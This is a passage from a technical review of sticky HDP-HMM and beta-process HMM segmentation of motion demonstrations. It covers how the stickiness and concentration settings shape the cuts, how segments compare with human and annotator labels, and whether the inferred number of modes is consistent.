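The effect of κ depends on the sampling rate. With κ = 9, the duration of 12.5 steps from the earlier example is 1.25 seconds at ten measurements per second but about a tenth of a second at 120. Raising κ to 119 restores the duration in seconds but not the balance between fit and switching, because a two-second reach now has 240 time steps instead of 20 but still incurs only one switching penalty. If the hand departs from the rule in the same way over several neighbouring frames, the model treats each frame as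 separate evidence for a cut. Faster sampling therefore tends to produce more cuts unless κ rises by a much larger factor than the sampling rate.

For the recorded meetings, Fox and colleagues used the sampling rate to control the level of detail. Their sound features came every 10 milliseconds, but speakers rarely talk for less than half a second, so they chose quarter-second blocks. With finer features, the model would have picked up changes within one person's speech. They also required each state to last at least two blocks, which ruled out turns shorter than half a second. These choices partly determined segment length before the sampler started.

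### What published comparisons add

Studies of these models seldom vary κ, γ, α and S₀ one at a time and report how the cuts move, so most of the evidence is indirect. It generally suggests that the emission model matters a great deal. In the meeting recordings, it mattered more than stickiness. Fox and colleagues also used a very strong prior on the emissions there, giving the covariance prior 1,000 degrees of freedom, roughly the weight of 1,000 quarter-second blocks, or four minutes of speech.

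When Fox and colleagues started the BP-AR-HMM sampler from the human labels for the exercise recordings, it consistently deleted the mode for side bends, which appeared in only one recording, and relabelled them as twists. Adding the missing exercises back lowered the joint probability. The likely reason is the large penalty for each extra mode. With 222 parameters per rule, the BIC approximation gives a penalty of about 510 nats for a mode with 100 time steps, which no plausible α_B could offset. The experiment did not confirm this explanation, because it did not test whether another VAR prior would have kept the side bends.

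*Keypoint-MoSeq* shows most clearly how changing the emission model can move the cuts. An earlier program, MoSeq, worked well on depth video of mice but produced implausibly short segments on body points tracked in ordinary video, because it treated small tracking errors as changes in movement. Smoothing the data first did not help, because it also blurred the real transitions. Keypoint-MoSeq models the tracking error separately from the animal's pose, and its segments have a median length of about 400 milliseconds.

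A recent comparison outside robotics varies the number of states. Ragu and Jonelagadda (2026), in *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking*, divided 57 medical consultations into emotional phases. As they added states to an ordinary Gaussian HMM, the likelihood kept rising, but beyond about four states the average phase became much shorter. Beyond eight, the extra states mostly captured brief or single-utterance phases. They then compared the ordinary HMM with a sticky HDP-HMM limited to eight states:

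| Measure | Gaussian HMM | Sticky HDP-HMM |
|---|---|---|
| Average phase, in utterances | 3.04 | 9.66 |
| Changes of phase per consultation | 21.11 | 5.33 |
| Phases with a single utterance | 56% | 6% |
| Average log likelihood | 45.61 | 44.19 |
| Agreement with reference labels (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The sticky model fitted slightly worse but agreed much better with the reference. However, a language model wrote the reference labels, under instructions to start a new phase only when a clinician would need to change approach and to ignore minor variations. Those instructions biased the reference toward long phases. The result might have been different if the language model had been told to mark every shift in mood. The comparison also changed both the prior and the fitting method, so it does not isolate the effect of κ.

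### Learning the settings from the data

A researcher can put priors on the hyperparameters and let the sampler infer them instead of choosing their values. In the 2014 model, Fox and colleagues did this for α_B, c, γ and κ but fixed the VAR prior using the covariance of the data. The sampler therefore inferred the prior on the number of modes, which usually has a small effect, while the settings that control the largest term stayed fixed.

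Learning general persistence works well, even from a poor prior. In the earlier simulation with fast switching, Fox and colleagues gave ρ = κ/(α + κ) a Beta(10, 1) prior, which puts a probability of about one in 10,000 on values below 0.4. The inferred values still centred close to the true value of 0.4.

The concentration parameters, by contrast, depend on the recording only through the current segmentation. With c = 1, the number of modes in five demonstrations has a Poisson distribution with mean 2.28α_B. If α_B has a Gamma(1, 1) prior, its posterior mean is 3.4 when the segmentation has ten modes and 6.4 when it has 20. A sampler that has divided every reach in two will therefore infer a larger α_B, which makes the extra modes more probable under the prior. The learned value thus provides little independent check on the segmentation.

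Learning the hyperparameters cannot recover the demonstrator's level of detail if two people with different steps in mind move identically. One person may think of picking up a marker as a single step, and another as reaching, closing the fingers and lifting. If their recordings are the same, both give the same likelihood at each hyperparameter setting, and therefore the same posterior. More demonstrations of the same kind would make the estimate of κ more precise but would not show which steps the demonstrator had in mind. That information has to come from another source, such as the demonstrator, the objects, or how the robot will use the pieces.

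### Separating persistence from order

Even when the data are informative, the sticky HDP-HMM prior cannot represent every pattern they might contain, because it has only two numbers to describe at least three relevant properties of a task. The ratio κ/(α + κ) sets how long modes last on average. The sum α + κ sets both how much their persistence varies and how much the next mode depends on the current one.

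For instance, (α, κ) = (1, 9) and (10, 90) give the same average transition probabilities. The larger values make all modes persist for similar lengths of time, but they also make all rows of the transition matrix similar, so the current action does little to predict the next one. They therefore poorly fit an assembly task with a fixed order, even if every action takes about two seconds. They also poorly fit someone clearing a table in no particular order, because grasps take half a second and carries take three.

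The *Disentangled Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* adds one hyperparameter to solve this. Each mode j has its own persistence sⱼ (the paper writes κⱼ), and a separate distribution chooses the next mode:

sⱼ ~ Beta(ρ₁, ρ₂)
π̄ⱼ ~ DP(α, β)
πⱼ = sⱼ δⱼ + (1 − sⱼ) π̄ⱼ.

At each time step, the system stays in mode j with probability sⱼ and otherwise draws its next mode from π̄ⱼ, which can also return j. Now ρ₁ and ρ₂ control the average persistence and its variation, and α controls only how similar the rows are. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.03. At ten measurements per second, the half-second grasp needs a persistence of about 0.8, which is plausible under Beta(9, 1) but more than three standard deviations from the mean under Beta(90, 10). Setting ρ₁ = κ and ρ₂ = α recovers the sticky model exactly.

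In simulations where persistence varied but all states led to the same destinations, the disentangled model correctly recovered a large α and small ρ₁ and ρ₂, while the sticky model estimated intermediate values. The disentangled model also labelled the data more accurately and predicted new data better, consistently across ten datasets. Its advantage was smaller when persistence was constant and the destinations varied. The paper suggests that self-transition probabilities alone carry less information about the hyperparameters than whole rows of the transition matrix do.

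On real recordings of neurons in a rat exploring a box, the two models performed similarly. On video of a mouse making decisions, reduced to nine measurements at 30 frames per second, the disentangled model predicted held-out trials much better than the sticky or original HDP-HMM. It found 22 states whose persistence varied widely, and it made fewer rapid switches than an ordinary autoregressive HMM with 16 states. All three nonparametric models used VAR emissions, so the better predictions are good evidence that the transition prior can matter as well as the emission model. The mouse video had no human labels, so these predictions do not show that the model's cuts were closer to those an observer would mark.

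Persistence in this model still depends only on the mode. *The Recurrent Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* (2024) uses logistic regression to let it depend on the current measurement as well. This could represent a robot's reach that becomes more likely to end as the hand nears the table.

### Choosing a level of detail

Researchers who study animal behaviour often choose the level of detail openly. *Keypoint-MoSeq* users set the stickiness to get segments of a chosen length, usually a few hundred milliseconds for mice. *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice* adjusted κ until the median segment lasted ten frames, or about 400 milliseconds, and kept the 32 modes that each made up more than 0.5% of the total.

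*DISSeCT*, a method for analysing rodent movement with inertial sensors, also includes a Keypoint-MoSeq analysis. The researchers tuned stickiness to give a median segment duration of 367 milliseconds, then fitted six models and kept the one with the best score. Their target matched earlier reports and was close to the 377 milliseconds that a changepoint method found in the sensor data. This independent measurement makes the target less arbitrary, though it still identifies changes in movement rather than purpose.

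The values of κ that meet such targets can be very large. *Vestibular nucleus stimulation for ameliorating locomotor dynamics in a Parkinsonian mouse model* reports κ = 10⁷ and 49 modes. *Social Exclusion Amplifies Behavioral Responses to Physical Pain via Insular Neuromodulation* reports κ ≥ 10¹² for its initial fit and κ ≥ 10⁹ for the full model, which found 87 modes. The researchers then combined these modes with seven other features and used a second HMM to group everything into four states, so the 87 modes were evidently a finer division than they needed.

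These numbers make no sense as beliefs about duration. *Sub-second analysis of locomotor activity in Parkinsonian mice* changed only κ and kept the program's defaults of α = 5.7, γ = 1,000 and at most 100 states. With those defaults and κ = 10⁷, the average self-transition probability implies that a movement lasts almost 20 hours at 25 frames per second. But each tenfold increase in κ adds only 2.3 nats to the penalty for a switch, so the penalty at κ = 10⁷ is about 19 nats, five times the 3.8 in the earlier example. If the VAR is slightly wrong, an unnecessary cut can raise the log likelihood by 19 nats within a few frames. The very large κ probably compensates for errors in the emission model.

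With the default γ of 1,000, the shared list hardly favours a small set of modes. In the finite approximation with 100 states, every state gets an overall weight near 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. Fox and colleagues point out that as γ tends to infinity, the truncated HDP-HMM becomes a model with independent rows.

If κ is tuned to produce a target median duration, that duration is no longer a finding about the animal, though the locations of the cuts still can be. In *Keypoint-MoSeq*, the cuts coincided with sudden changes in head acceleration and rotation recorded by a separate sensor, and the program typically placed one cut at the start of a rear and one at the end. It also identified faster movements aligned with sniffing. A recording can thus contain real structure at several timescales, and κ determines the timescale at which the model segments it.

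Grigore and Scassellati (2017), in *Discovering Action Primitive Granularity from Human Motion for Human-Robot Collaboration*, address the same choice for robots. They ask whether brushing one's teeth should be one primitive or be split into grabbing the toothbrush, adding toothpaste and brushing. They argue that existing methods stop at an arbitrary level of granularity and often rely on clear, repetitive actions that are easy to label. Their framework uses motion capture of both hands and objects to select a level for a particular application. Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, describe this framework as a beta process HMM combined with clustering, where cluster quality determines the level.

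This replaces a target duration with a criterion that can vary by task. Recording the objects as well as the hand should help separate actions with similar hand motions. But whether clusters are compact and well separated depends on the measurements, so merging two steps with nearly the same motion, such as picking up and putting down, can still improve the clusters.

### A sensitivity check

The following procedure tests how much a segmentation depends on the model's settings. It needs reference labels only in the last step.

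1. Run the sampler about ten times at the chosen settings with different random seeds. Record the number of modes, the number of cuts and the median segment length in seconds. The differences between runs show how much variation comes from the sampler alone.
2. Change one setting at a time and repeat the runs. Multiply and divide κ, L and the concentration parameters by ten, and S₀ by five. For long recordings, try a much wider range of κ. If the sampler infers a setting, change the prior on it instead.
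3. Halve and double the sampling rate, if the original recording allows it. Recompute S₀ from the resampled data, and adjust κ to keep the expected duration the same in seconds.
4. For each cut, calculate the share of runs that place one within, say, 0.2 seconds of it. For each pair of segments, calculate the share that put both in the same mode.
5. Where two segments share a mode under some settings but not others, compute the three terms of the log odds. If the total is within a few nats of zero, the model has no strong preference, and α_B or γ could decide the outcome. If it is hundreds of nats from zero, only the VAR prior, the choice of measurements or a large number of switches is likely to reverse it.
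6. Show the demonstrator the unstable cuts and ask which ones separate steps of the task. Choose the settings using those answers, then test them on demonstrations that played no part in the choice.

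## Agreement with human labels

Checking whether the segments match steps that people recognise requires human labels, because a sensitivity check can only show which cuts are stable. Fox and colleagues ran the main test of this kind for the BP-AR-HMM in 2014, using exercise recordings from Carnegie Mellon University's motion-capture database.

### Six exercise recordings

Fox and colleagues used six recordings, three from each of two people. They chose these because the recordings had many exercises in common, such as squats and jogging, while several other exercises, such as side bends, appeared in only one. The beta process is designed for such partly overlapping sets of movements. The researchers kept 12 of the database's 62 positions and joint angles: one torso position, one neck angle, two waist angles, and the left and right angles at the shoulders, wrists, knees and feet.

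The Hamming error of nearly 20% is for the most probable sample from the BP-AR-HMM runs, which Fox and colleagues chose without looking at the labels. They compared it with an ordinary HMM and a Gaussian mixture, which groups measurements without regard to their order. Both of these models need a fixed number of modes. They fitted each model to the raw measurements and to first differences, and kept the most likely of 25 fits. Both models had higher errors than the BP-AR-HMM at every number of modes they tried.

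Fox and colleagues credit the beta process for this result. The mixture and the HMM, each given 12 modes to match the 12 labelled exercises, used almost every mode in almost every recording, while the BP-AR-HMM came closer to the annotators' table of who did which exercise. The explanation is plausible, but the models also differed in their emissions and fitting methods. Testing an HMM with 12 VAR modes would have isolated how much of the improvement came from the VAR dynamics alone.

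### Starting the sampler from the human labels

An error of 20% can arise because the sampler missed a segmentation that is both more accurate and more probable under the model. It can also arise because the model gives a wrong segmentation a higher probability than the right one, in which case running the sampler longer would not help.

Search problems alone do not explain the disagreement with the human labels. Fox and colleagues started some runs from those labels, so the sampler did not have to find them. If search had been the only problem, the sampler should have stayed close to the labels, but it relabeled side bends as twists.

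This alone does not prove that the model is at fault, since a sampler can drift away from the most probable segmentation when many slightly less probable ones are nearby. The decisive evidence is that the joint probability fell when the researchers restored the deleted exercises, which means the human segmentation was not even a local peak.

The runs that started from the human labels settled at about the same joint probability as the best run that started with a single mode. The ordinary search had therefore found an explanation about as probable without using the labels. Fox and colleagues conclude that future work should improve the model of movement within each mode.

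"The model" here includes the VAR rule, its prior and the choice of measurements, and the control does not show which of these is responsible. Besides the large penalty for an extra mode, the cause may be that only two of the 12 measurements are waist angles, which leaves little to distinguish a bend from a twist.

Side bends occur in only one of the six recordings, so they probably account for a small part of the 20%. The model also split some exercises into two or more modes, both in an earlier version of the paper, *Joint Modeling of Multiple Related Time Series via the Beta Process* (2011), and in the 2014 paper. Because the model merges some exercises and divides others, a single change to the stickiness or the concentration parameters is unlikely to correct both errors.

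Someone teaching a robot usually starts without labels. Labelling one or two demonstrations by hand would be enough to run a small version of this control, which would show whether more computing time is worth trying.

### A larger set without labels

The larger set contains all 124 recordings in the database's "Physical Activities & Sports" category, including the original six, and the model found 33 modes in it. Half of the recordings are shorter than about ten seconds, and the longest lasts about two and a half minutes.

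The paper has no human labels against which to measure error. It illustrates 16 of the modes with skeleton drawings of segments that last at least a second, and the researchers named these modes after seeing the results. The resemblance within each group is weak evidence of agreement with human judgment, because naming a group of similar movements is easier than predicting it, and the drawings omit shorter segments and the other 17 modes. A stronger test would be to have people sort the same segments without having seen the model's output.

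### Different mistakes with the same score

In a 20-second demonstration with 200 time steps and ten cuts, a model that places every cut a fifth of a second late mislabels 20 steps, for a Hamming error of 10%. The error is also 10% if the model places every cut correctly but labels a two-second wipe as carrying. A robot could probably work with the first segmentation, but it would not learn to wipe from the second. If the label also switched briefly ten times, for one time step each, this would add 20 cuts but only 5 percentage points of error.

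The Hamming error is also not corrected for chance agreement. If jogging fills 60% of a recording, a model that assigns the whole recording to one mode has an error of only 40%.

Boundary scores measure the cuts directly, but they need a tolerance. A common choice is to count a cut as correct if it is within 1% of the recording's length of the true cut. That is 0.2 seconds for a 20-second demonstration and six seconds for a ten-minute one, which is long enough to contain several steps. These scores also don't measure whether the model gives the same label to repetitions of a movement.

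The level of detail in the reference labels can matter as much as the accuracy of the model. Suppose a person reaches for 20 time steps, grasps for five, carries for 20 and releases for five. One annotator labels these four actions separately, and another labels only "pick up" and "put down". A model that finds the four actions perfectly has no error against the first annotator but a 20% error against the second, because only two of its modes can match a label. A model that finds the two larger actions perfectly has a 20% error against the first annotator and none against the second. Either model would look as inaccurate as the BP-AR-HMM did on the exercises if it were scored against the annotator who used the other level of detail.

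Real models can differ far more than this. *Vector Autoregressive POMDP Model Learning and Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) reports three modes with independent emissions and 53 with autoregressive emissions, learned from the same training data. The paper interprets the extra modes as movements that the simpler model missed. If the reference had 12 labels, at least 41 of the 53 modes would count entirely as errors, even if they were real movements.

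### Separating the types of error

*Toward Interpretable Evaluation Measures for Time Series Segmentation* (Chavelli, Boniol and Thomazo, 2025) matches modes to labels with the Hungarian algorithm, then sorts the remaining errors into four types. The examples here use the block task.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The label of one step extends into a neighbouring step | "Reach" continues after the gripper starts to close |
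| Isolation | A wrong label appears in the middle of one step | Half a second of "grasp" during a carry |
| Transition | One wrong label covers parts of two steps | An extra mode covers the end of the reach and the start of the grasp |
| Missing | One wrong label covers three or more different steps | An extra mode runs through grasping, carrying and releasing |

The State Matching Score starts at 1 and subtracts both the share of mislabelled time steps and a penalty that depends on the type of error. Without the penalties, it equals 1 minus the Hamming error, but the penalties can push it below zero.

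The error categories do not always reflect how serious a mistake is. If a model labels an entire grasp as part of the reach before it, the definitions count this as a delay, because the wrong label continues from a correctly labelled neighbour. But a robot would have lost the grasp as a separate step. Brief steps are especially likely to be mislabelled this way.

### Tests on other labelled recordings

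*TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the score to 592 labelled recordings from eight datasets. It compared 26 segmentation methods, but not the BP-AR-HMM or the sticky HDP-HMM. The most similar method it tested was an HDP-HSMM with Gaussian emissions instead of VAR rules. The HDP-HSMM gives each mode its own distribution of durations.

Nine of the recordings are motion capture, each with four measurements and three to nine activities. The table gives the average scores of the methods that had to infer the number of activities. For the tuned scores, the researchers used the labels to select the best settings for this dataset.

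| Method | How it works | Default score | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPlait | Chooses a set of HMMs by the length of the encoded data | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Time2State | Clusters short windows after a neural network has encoded them | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CLaP | Divides the recording, then groups the segments | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| E2USD | Clusters encoded windows, with a different network | 0.77 | 0.77 |
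| HDP-HSMM | Infers segments and modes together | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The HDP-HSMM's average Hamming error after tuning was at most 31%, because the penalties only lower the score. This is not directly comparable with the 20% in the exercise test, where the recordings had more measurements and more activities. The benchmark also scored each recording separately, so it did not test whether a model recognises the same movement in two recordings.

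CLaP was the best method over all 592 recordings, with an average tuned score of 0.63 against 0.48 for the HDP-HSMM. It works in two stages, an approach that Fox and colleagues criticised when they argued for segmenting and grouping together. The result does not refute their argument, because the HDP-HSMM's emissions were so simple, but it shows that joint inference cannot make up for a poor description of the movement.

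CLaP and the HDP-HSMM both did poorly on 120 test cycles of hydraulic pumps, each with more than 40 operating states. After tuning, they scored 0.04 and −0.04 respectively, while the two methods that cluster windows reached about 0.4. For methods that label states, the boundary score and the state score were within 0.05 of each other in 41% of runs on recordings without repeated states, but in only 23% of runs on recordings with them. Good boundaries were therefore a weaker guide to good labels when states recurred, so reusable primitives need to be evaluated on their labels as well as their boundaries.

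The HDP-HSMM tended to under-segment, with delays and missing steps making up most of its penalty. The 2025 study by Chavelli and colleagues had found the opposite, with the HDP-HSMM among the methods that produced more isolated errors. The two studies used different sets of recordings and probably different settings, so their results don't support describing this family of models as generally prone to over- or under-segmentation.

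In robot demonstrations, a method can also detect real movements that are not part of the task. Röfer, Heppert and Valada (2026), in *SparTa*, tested a method that follows how objects move together, rather than an HMM, on 950 demonstrations of 27 tasks. They listed the events they expected in each demonstration. The method found all the expected events in the right order in 85% of cases, against 65% for an earlier method, but it also produced about 20% too many events on average. In one of the two datasets, many of the extra events were accidents, such as bumping into a cabinet door. The method had correctly detected these changes in the scene, but they counted as errors because no one had intended them.

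The second measure is the difference between the number of events found and the number expected, divided by the number expected. Because it is signed, 20% too many events in one demonstration and 20% too few in another average to zero. Reporting overcounts and undercounts separately for each demonstration would avoid this.

Other work applies the Bayesian models themselves to everyday activities. *Transform-Invariant Non-Parametric Clustering of Covariance Matrices* (2017) scores a sticky HDP-HMM on grating, rolling and peeling as a baseline for its own method. *Unsupervised Semantic Parsing of Video Collections* (2015) uses a beta process HMM to find activity steps in videos. For testing, the researchers labelled a small part of the collection frame by frame, and they withheld the step names and boundaries from the model.

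### How far annotators agree

All these scores treat one set of labels as the truth. *COMPASS* (Hutchinson, Reyes and colleagues, 2022) tested how reproducible such labels are for JIGSAWS, a widely used set of recordings of people practising surgical tasks with a robot. Three annotators independently labelled some of the recordings for what each tool was holding or touching, for basic actions such as "grasp" and "release", and for surgical gestures such as "pushing needle through tissue".

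The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Task | Holding and touching | Basic actions | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Needle passing | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
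| Knot tying | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

For gestures in needle passing, the annotators disagreed 92% as often as chance would predict. Gestures are the closest of the three to intended steps, since the field defines a gesture as a motion with a specific intent. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that an annotator has to anticipate the surgeon's next action to decide when a gesture has ended. By contrast, an annotator can usually see in the video whether a tool is holding a needle.

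The new gesture labels also agreed poorly with the original ones, which a single annotator had made in consultation with a surgeon. Alpha was 0.34 for suturing and below 0.1 for the other two tasks. Some of the disagreement reflects differences in skill, since one annotator matched the original labels at 65% of time steps and the other two at only 27% and 35%. Better training would probably raise agreement. Studies cited in *Towards Surgical Context Inference and Translation to Gestures* (2023) found errors in only about 2–10% of the original labels. Checking existing labels for mistakes may well produce more agreement than labelling the same video from scratch.

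Disagreement between annotators limits how well any model can score. If two annotators disagree at 30% of time steps, even after the best matching of their labels, every segmentation must disagree with at least one of them at 15% or more. Fox and colleagues scored the exercise recordings against only one labelling, so their 20% error rate can't be compared with a human one. Exercises have familiar names and usually repeat several times, so annotators would probably agree much better on them than on surgical gestures. On a surgical task, a model with a 20% error rate might be doing as well as a second annotator. On the exercise recordings, the model replaced side bends with twists, which is a clear mistake however well annotators agree.

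*Neural Network-Based In-Contact Task Segmentation of Demonstrated Robot Motions via Hand Guiding* (Hartwig, Kögler and Henrich, 2026) describes how labellers mark boundaries in demonstrations where a person moves a robot's arm by hand, for instance to wipe a whiteboard. The approach to the board ends when the sponge touches it, which a force sensor records. The start of the approach is harder to place because the arm is already moving freely through the air and there is no contact to detect. The labellers therefore mark "possible" start points, where the person's behaviour seems to change, instead of one exact boundary.

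## Whether the inferred number of modes can be trusted

An estimate of the number of modes is consistent if the posterior probability of the true number approaches 1 as the data grow without limit. Consistency does not guarantee a good answer from five demonstrations, but without it, even recording 100 may not correct a wrong count. Most of the theory on consistency concerns mixture models, which ignore the order of the observations.

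### Stray clusters in a correct model

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, consider data drawn from one normal distribution with variance 1. They model the data with a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions with the same variance and a fixed concentration parameter (γ in the stick-breaking construction). The correct number of clusters is one, but the posterior probability of one cluster goes to 0 as the number of data points grows.

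The reason is that, in the Chinese restaurant process, the number of ways to form an extra cluster offsets the prior penalty for adding one. With a concentration of 1, moving one particular measurement out of a cluster of n into its own cluster divides the prior probability by n − 1. But any of the n measurements could be moved, so these n partitions together have about the same prior probability as the single cluster, however large n is. Partitions that split off a pair add about half as much, those that split off a triple about a third, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit as n increases.

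The model can learn the overall distribution correctly and still miscount its components, because stray clusters can hold a tiny share of the data. Miller and Harrison's *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) proves that the inferred number of components is inconsistent for many other component distributions, including multivariate Gaussians. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the result to a wider family of priors.

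These proofs hold the concentration fixed, but most researchers give it a prior and infer it. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that this can restore consistency. When a few clusters explain a large dataset, the inferred concentration shrinks towards zero, which makes each further cluster less probable. The prior factor for one extra cluster falls slowly, roughly as 1/ln n, so it only halves as n grows from 100 to 10,000 measurements.

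The general proof also requires components with bounded ranges that do not overlap. Gaussian noise in a VAR is unbounded, so the result is encouraging for movement data but does not apply to it. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) suggests that, for realistic amounts of data, the choice of concentration parameter may matter more than behavior in the limit of infinite data.

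### Components with the wrong shape

A more direct solution is to put a prior on the number of components itself, which gives a consistent count if the component shapes are exactly right. But Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that if the shapes are even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number goes to 0 as data accumulate, so the estimate grows without bound.

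The proof has two steps. First, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on distributions closer and closer to the true one. Second, if the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed shapes, then for any k, mixtures with at most k components cannot get arbitrarily close to it. The second step holds under mild technical conditions, which Gaussian components satisfy. The posterior probability of any fixed number of components therefore goes to zero as the data grow.

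Cai and colleagues also fitted Gaussian mixtures to growing datasets of 50 to 10,000 points. The number of components settled at the correct value for Gaussian data but kept rising for data from Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails. It also kept rising when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution. For gene activity in mouse brain cells, the number matched the accepted number of groups with 100 cells, then rose as the researchers added cells. At each size, the posterior over the number of components was narrow.

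If the prior sets a maximum number of components, the posterior typically concentrates at that maximum. Cai and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that Dirichlet process mixtures diverge in the same way. Ascolani and colleagues also expect their consistency result to fail if the component shape is even slightly wrong.

### What carries over to hidden Markov models

Gassiat and Rousseau (2012), in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models*, gave what they believed was the first proof that a Bayesian method can consistently estimate the number of states in an HMM. Their method fits an HMM with at least as many states as the true number. It then ignores states that the chain rarely visits, merges states with nearly equal parameters, and counts the states that remain.

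The prior must also discourage chains that almost never move between some of their states. A surplus state can produce such chains, and they disrupt the estimate. To make them improbable, the Dirichlet prior weights for each transition row must add up to more than k(k − 1 + d), where d is the number of emission parameters per state. For ten states and a Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance matrix over eight measurements, d is 44 and the total must exceed 530. In the earlier examples with α = 1 and κ = 9, the total was 10.

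Van Havre, Rousseau and colleagues (2016), in *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states*, found priors that strongly favour a few destinations and empty the surplus states instead of merging them with real ones. In the same ten-state example, if the true number of states is unknown, the row total would have to exceed 10,000, or about 17 minutes of imaginary recording at ten measurements per second. For samples in the hundreds, they used less extreme priors because of computational problems.

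Neither theorem covers the HDP-HMM or the BP-AR-HMM. Both assume a known maximum number of states, emission distributions of the correct form, and measurements that are independent given the states. A VAR violates the independence assumption. Both theorems also require every transition between true states to have positive probability, but in the block task a reach never leads straight to a release. Gassiat and Rousseau assume that the rows of the transition matrix are independent and share the same prior, whereas in the HDP-HMM the rows depend on one another through β and stickiness gives each a different prior. They also assume a single recording that grows longer, while a BP-AR-HMM usually receives more demonstrations, each with its own transitions.

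The cancellation behind the stray clusters seems to carry over. Suppose a recording has stayed in mode A for n steps, and consider a one-step visit to an unused mode B. With α = 1, κ = 9 and β = 0.2 for each mode, the prior probability of moving to B is about 0.2/n, and the probability of returning to A on the next step is 0.02. The visit could happen at any of about n steps, so the total prior probability of such a visit, relative to no visit, is about 0.004 regardless of n. Without stickiness (κ = 0), it would be 0.04. Stickiness therefore makes these stray modes rarer, but more data do not remove them.

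The beta process has a similar problem. With α_B fixed at 2 and c = 1, the expected number of modes that appear in only one demonstration is two under the prior, whether there are five demonstrations of the task or 100. Inferring the concentration can solve this problem in a Dirichlet process mixture, but the mixture theorem does not establish whether inferring α_B solves it for the beta process.

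The theorem of Cai and colleagues does not cover HMMs either, but its logic probably applies to them. *Penalized estimation in high-dimensional hidden Markov models with state-specific graphical models* (2012) points out that if the HMM is slightly wrong, even a large sample leads only to the model closest to the true distribution, which may not have the scientifically correct number of states. This is consistent with the simulations by Pohle and colleagues, in which BIC selected extra states that compensated for structure missing from the model.

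A misspecified transition model can produce extra states, just as a misspecified emission model can. Mignemi and colleagues simulated 30 series of 30 steps from two well-separated Gaussian states. The infinite HMM found two states when the transition matrix was constant but three when it changed halfway through, even though the emission model was correct. Each result comes from a single simulated dataset.

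### A reach that splits as demonstrations accumulate

*Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) warns that an infinite HMM may add states to fit gradual drift in a recording. A smooth reach poses a similar problem. If a hand moves from −10 to 10 in 20 steps along −10 cos(πt/20), its steps grow from 0.12 to 1.56 and then shrink again.

A first-order rule with a constant term, yₜ = a yₜ₋₁ + b + eₜ, cannot represent both speeding up and slowing down. The best single rule predicts a step of about 1 throughout, with a typical error of 0.48. Separate rules for the two halves, with a = 1.15 and a = 0.86, reduce the error to 0.19. If ordinary unsteadiness adds independent errors of 0.5, the total error is about 0.693 with one rule and 0.534 with two. Splitting then improves the fit by 20 × ln(0.693/0.534), or 5.2 nats per reach.

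Suppose that N demonstrations each contain one such reach. Splitting the reach into two modes adds one switch per demonstration, each with the same 3.8-nat penalty as before. It also adds a rule and a column in the table of modes. BIC approximates the penalty for the rule's three parameters as 1.5 ln(10N), since the new mode has 10N time steps. With α_B = 2 and c = 1, the beta process adds a penalty of ln(N/2) for the column, since all N demonstrations use the second mode. These numbers are illustrative.

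| Demonstrations | Gain in fit | Switching penalty | Penalty for the extra mode | Log odds of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 11.4 | 5.5 | −1.3 |
| 5 | 26 | 19 | 6.8 | +0.2 |
| 10 | 52 | 38 | 8.5 | +5.5 |
| 100 | 520 | 380 | 14.3 | +125.7 |

With three demonstrations, the odds are almost four to one in favour of one mode. With five they are roughly even, and with ten they are about 245 to one in favour of two modes. The task is the same in each case. The odds shift because the gain in fit from the extra mode grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, while the penalty for adding it grows only logarithmically.

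The switching penalty also grows in proportion to N, so it can prevent the split. Raising κ to 90 would increase the penalty to 6.1 nats per reach, more than the 5.2 that the split gains. The reach would then stay whole regardless of the number of demonstrations, as long as κ stayed fixed and each demonstration had its own transition rows. If demonstrations shared rows, repeated switches at the same point would raise their estimated probability, so the penalty per reach would shrink as the data grew.

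### Remedies and their costs

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose a posterior that allows for small errors in the model. This coarsened posterior is conditioned on the model producing data close to the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data as in ordinary Bayesian inference. For one way of measuring closeness, raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 gives a good approximation that is often easy to compute with standard methods.

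In the reach example, raising the likelihood to the power 1/2 would reduce the gain from splitting to 2.6 nats, less than the 3.8-nat penalty for switching. Without that penalty, a fixed power would only delay the split, because the reduced gain still grows in proportion to N, so the power would have to fall as the data grow. Someone must also decide how much error to tolerate, and any tolerance weakens the evidence for subtle but real steps as well as for false ones.

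Another option is to merge similar modes and discard tiny ones after fitting. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* discusses one such procedure, Merge-Truncate-Merge, which may recover the correct count when the component shapes are right. Miller and Harrison object that people who ignore tiny clusters abandon the original model without specifying one that would justify the new answer. The procedure would not help with the smooth reach either, because the reach's two modes each cover half the movement and have clearly different rules.

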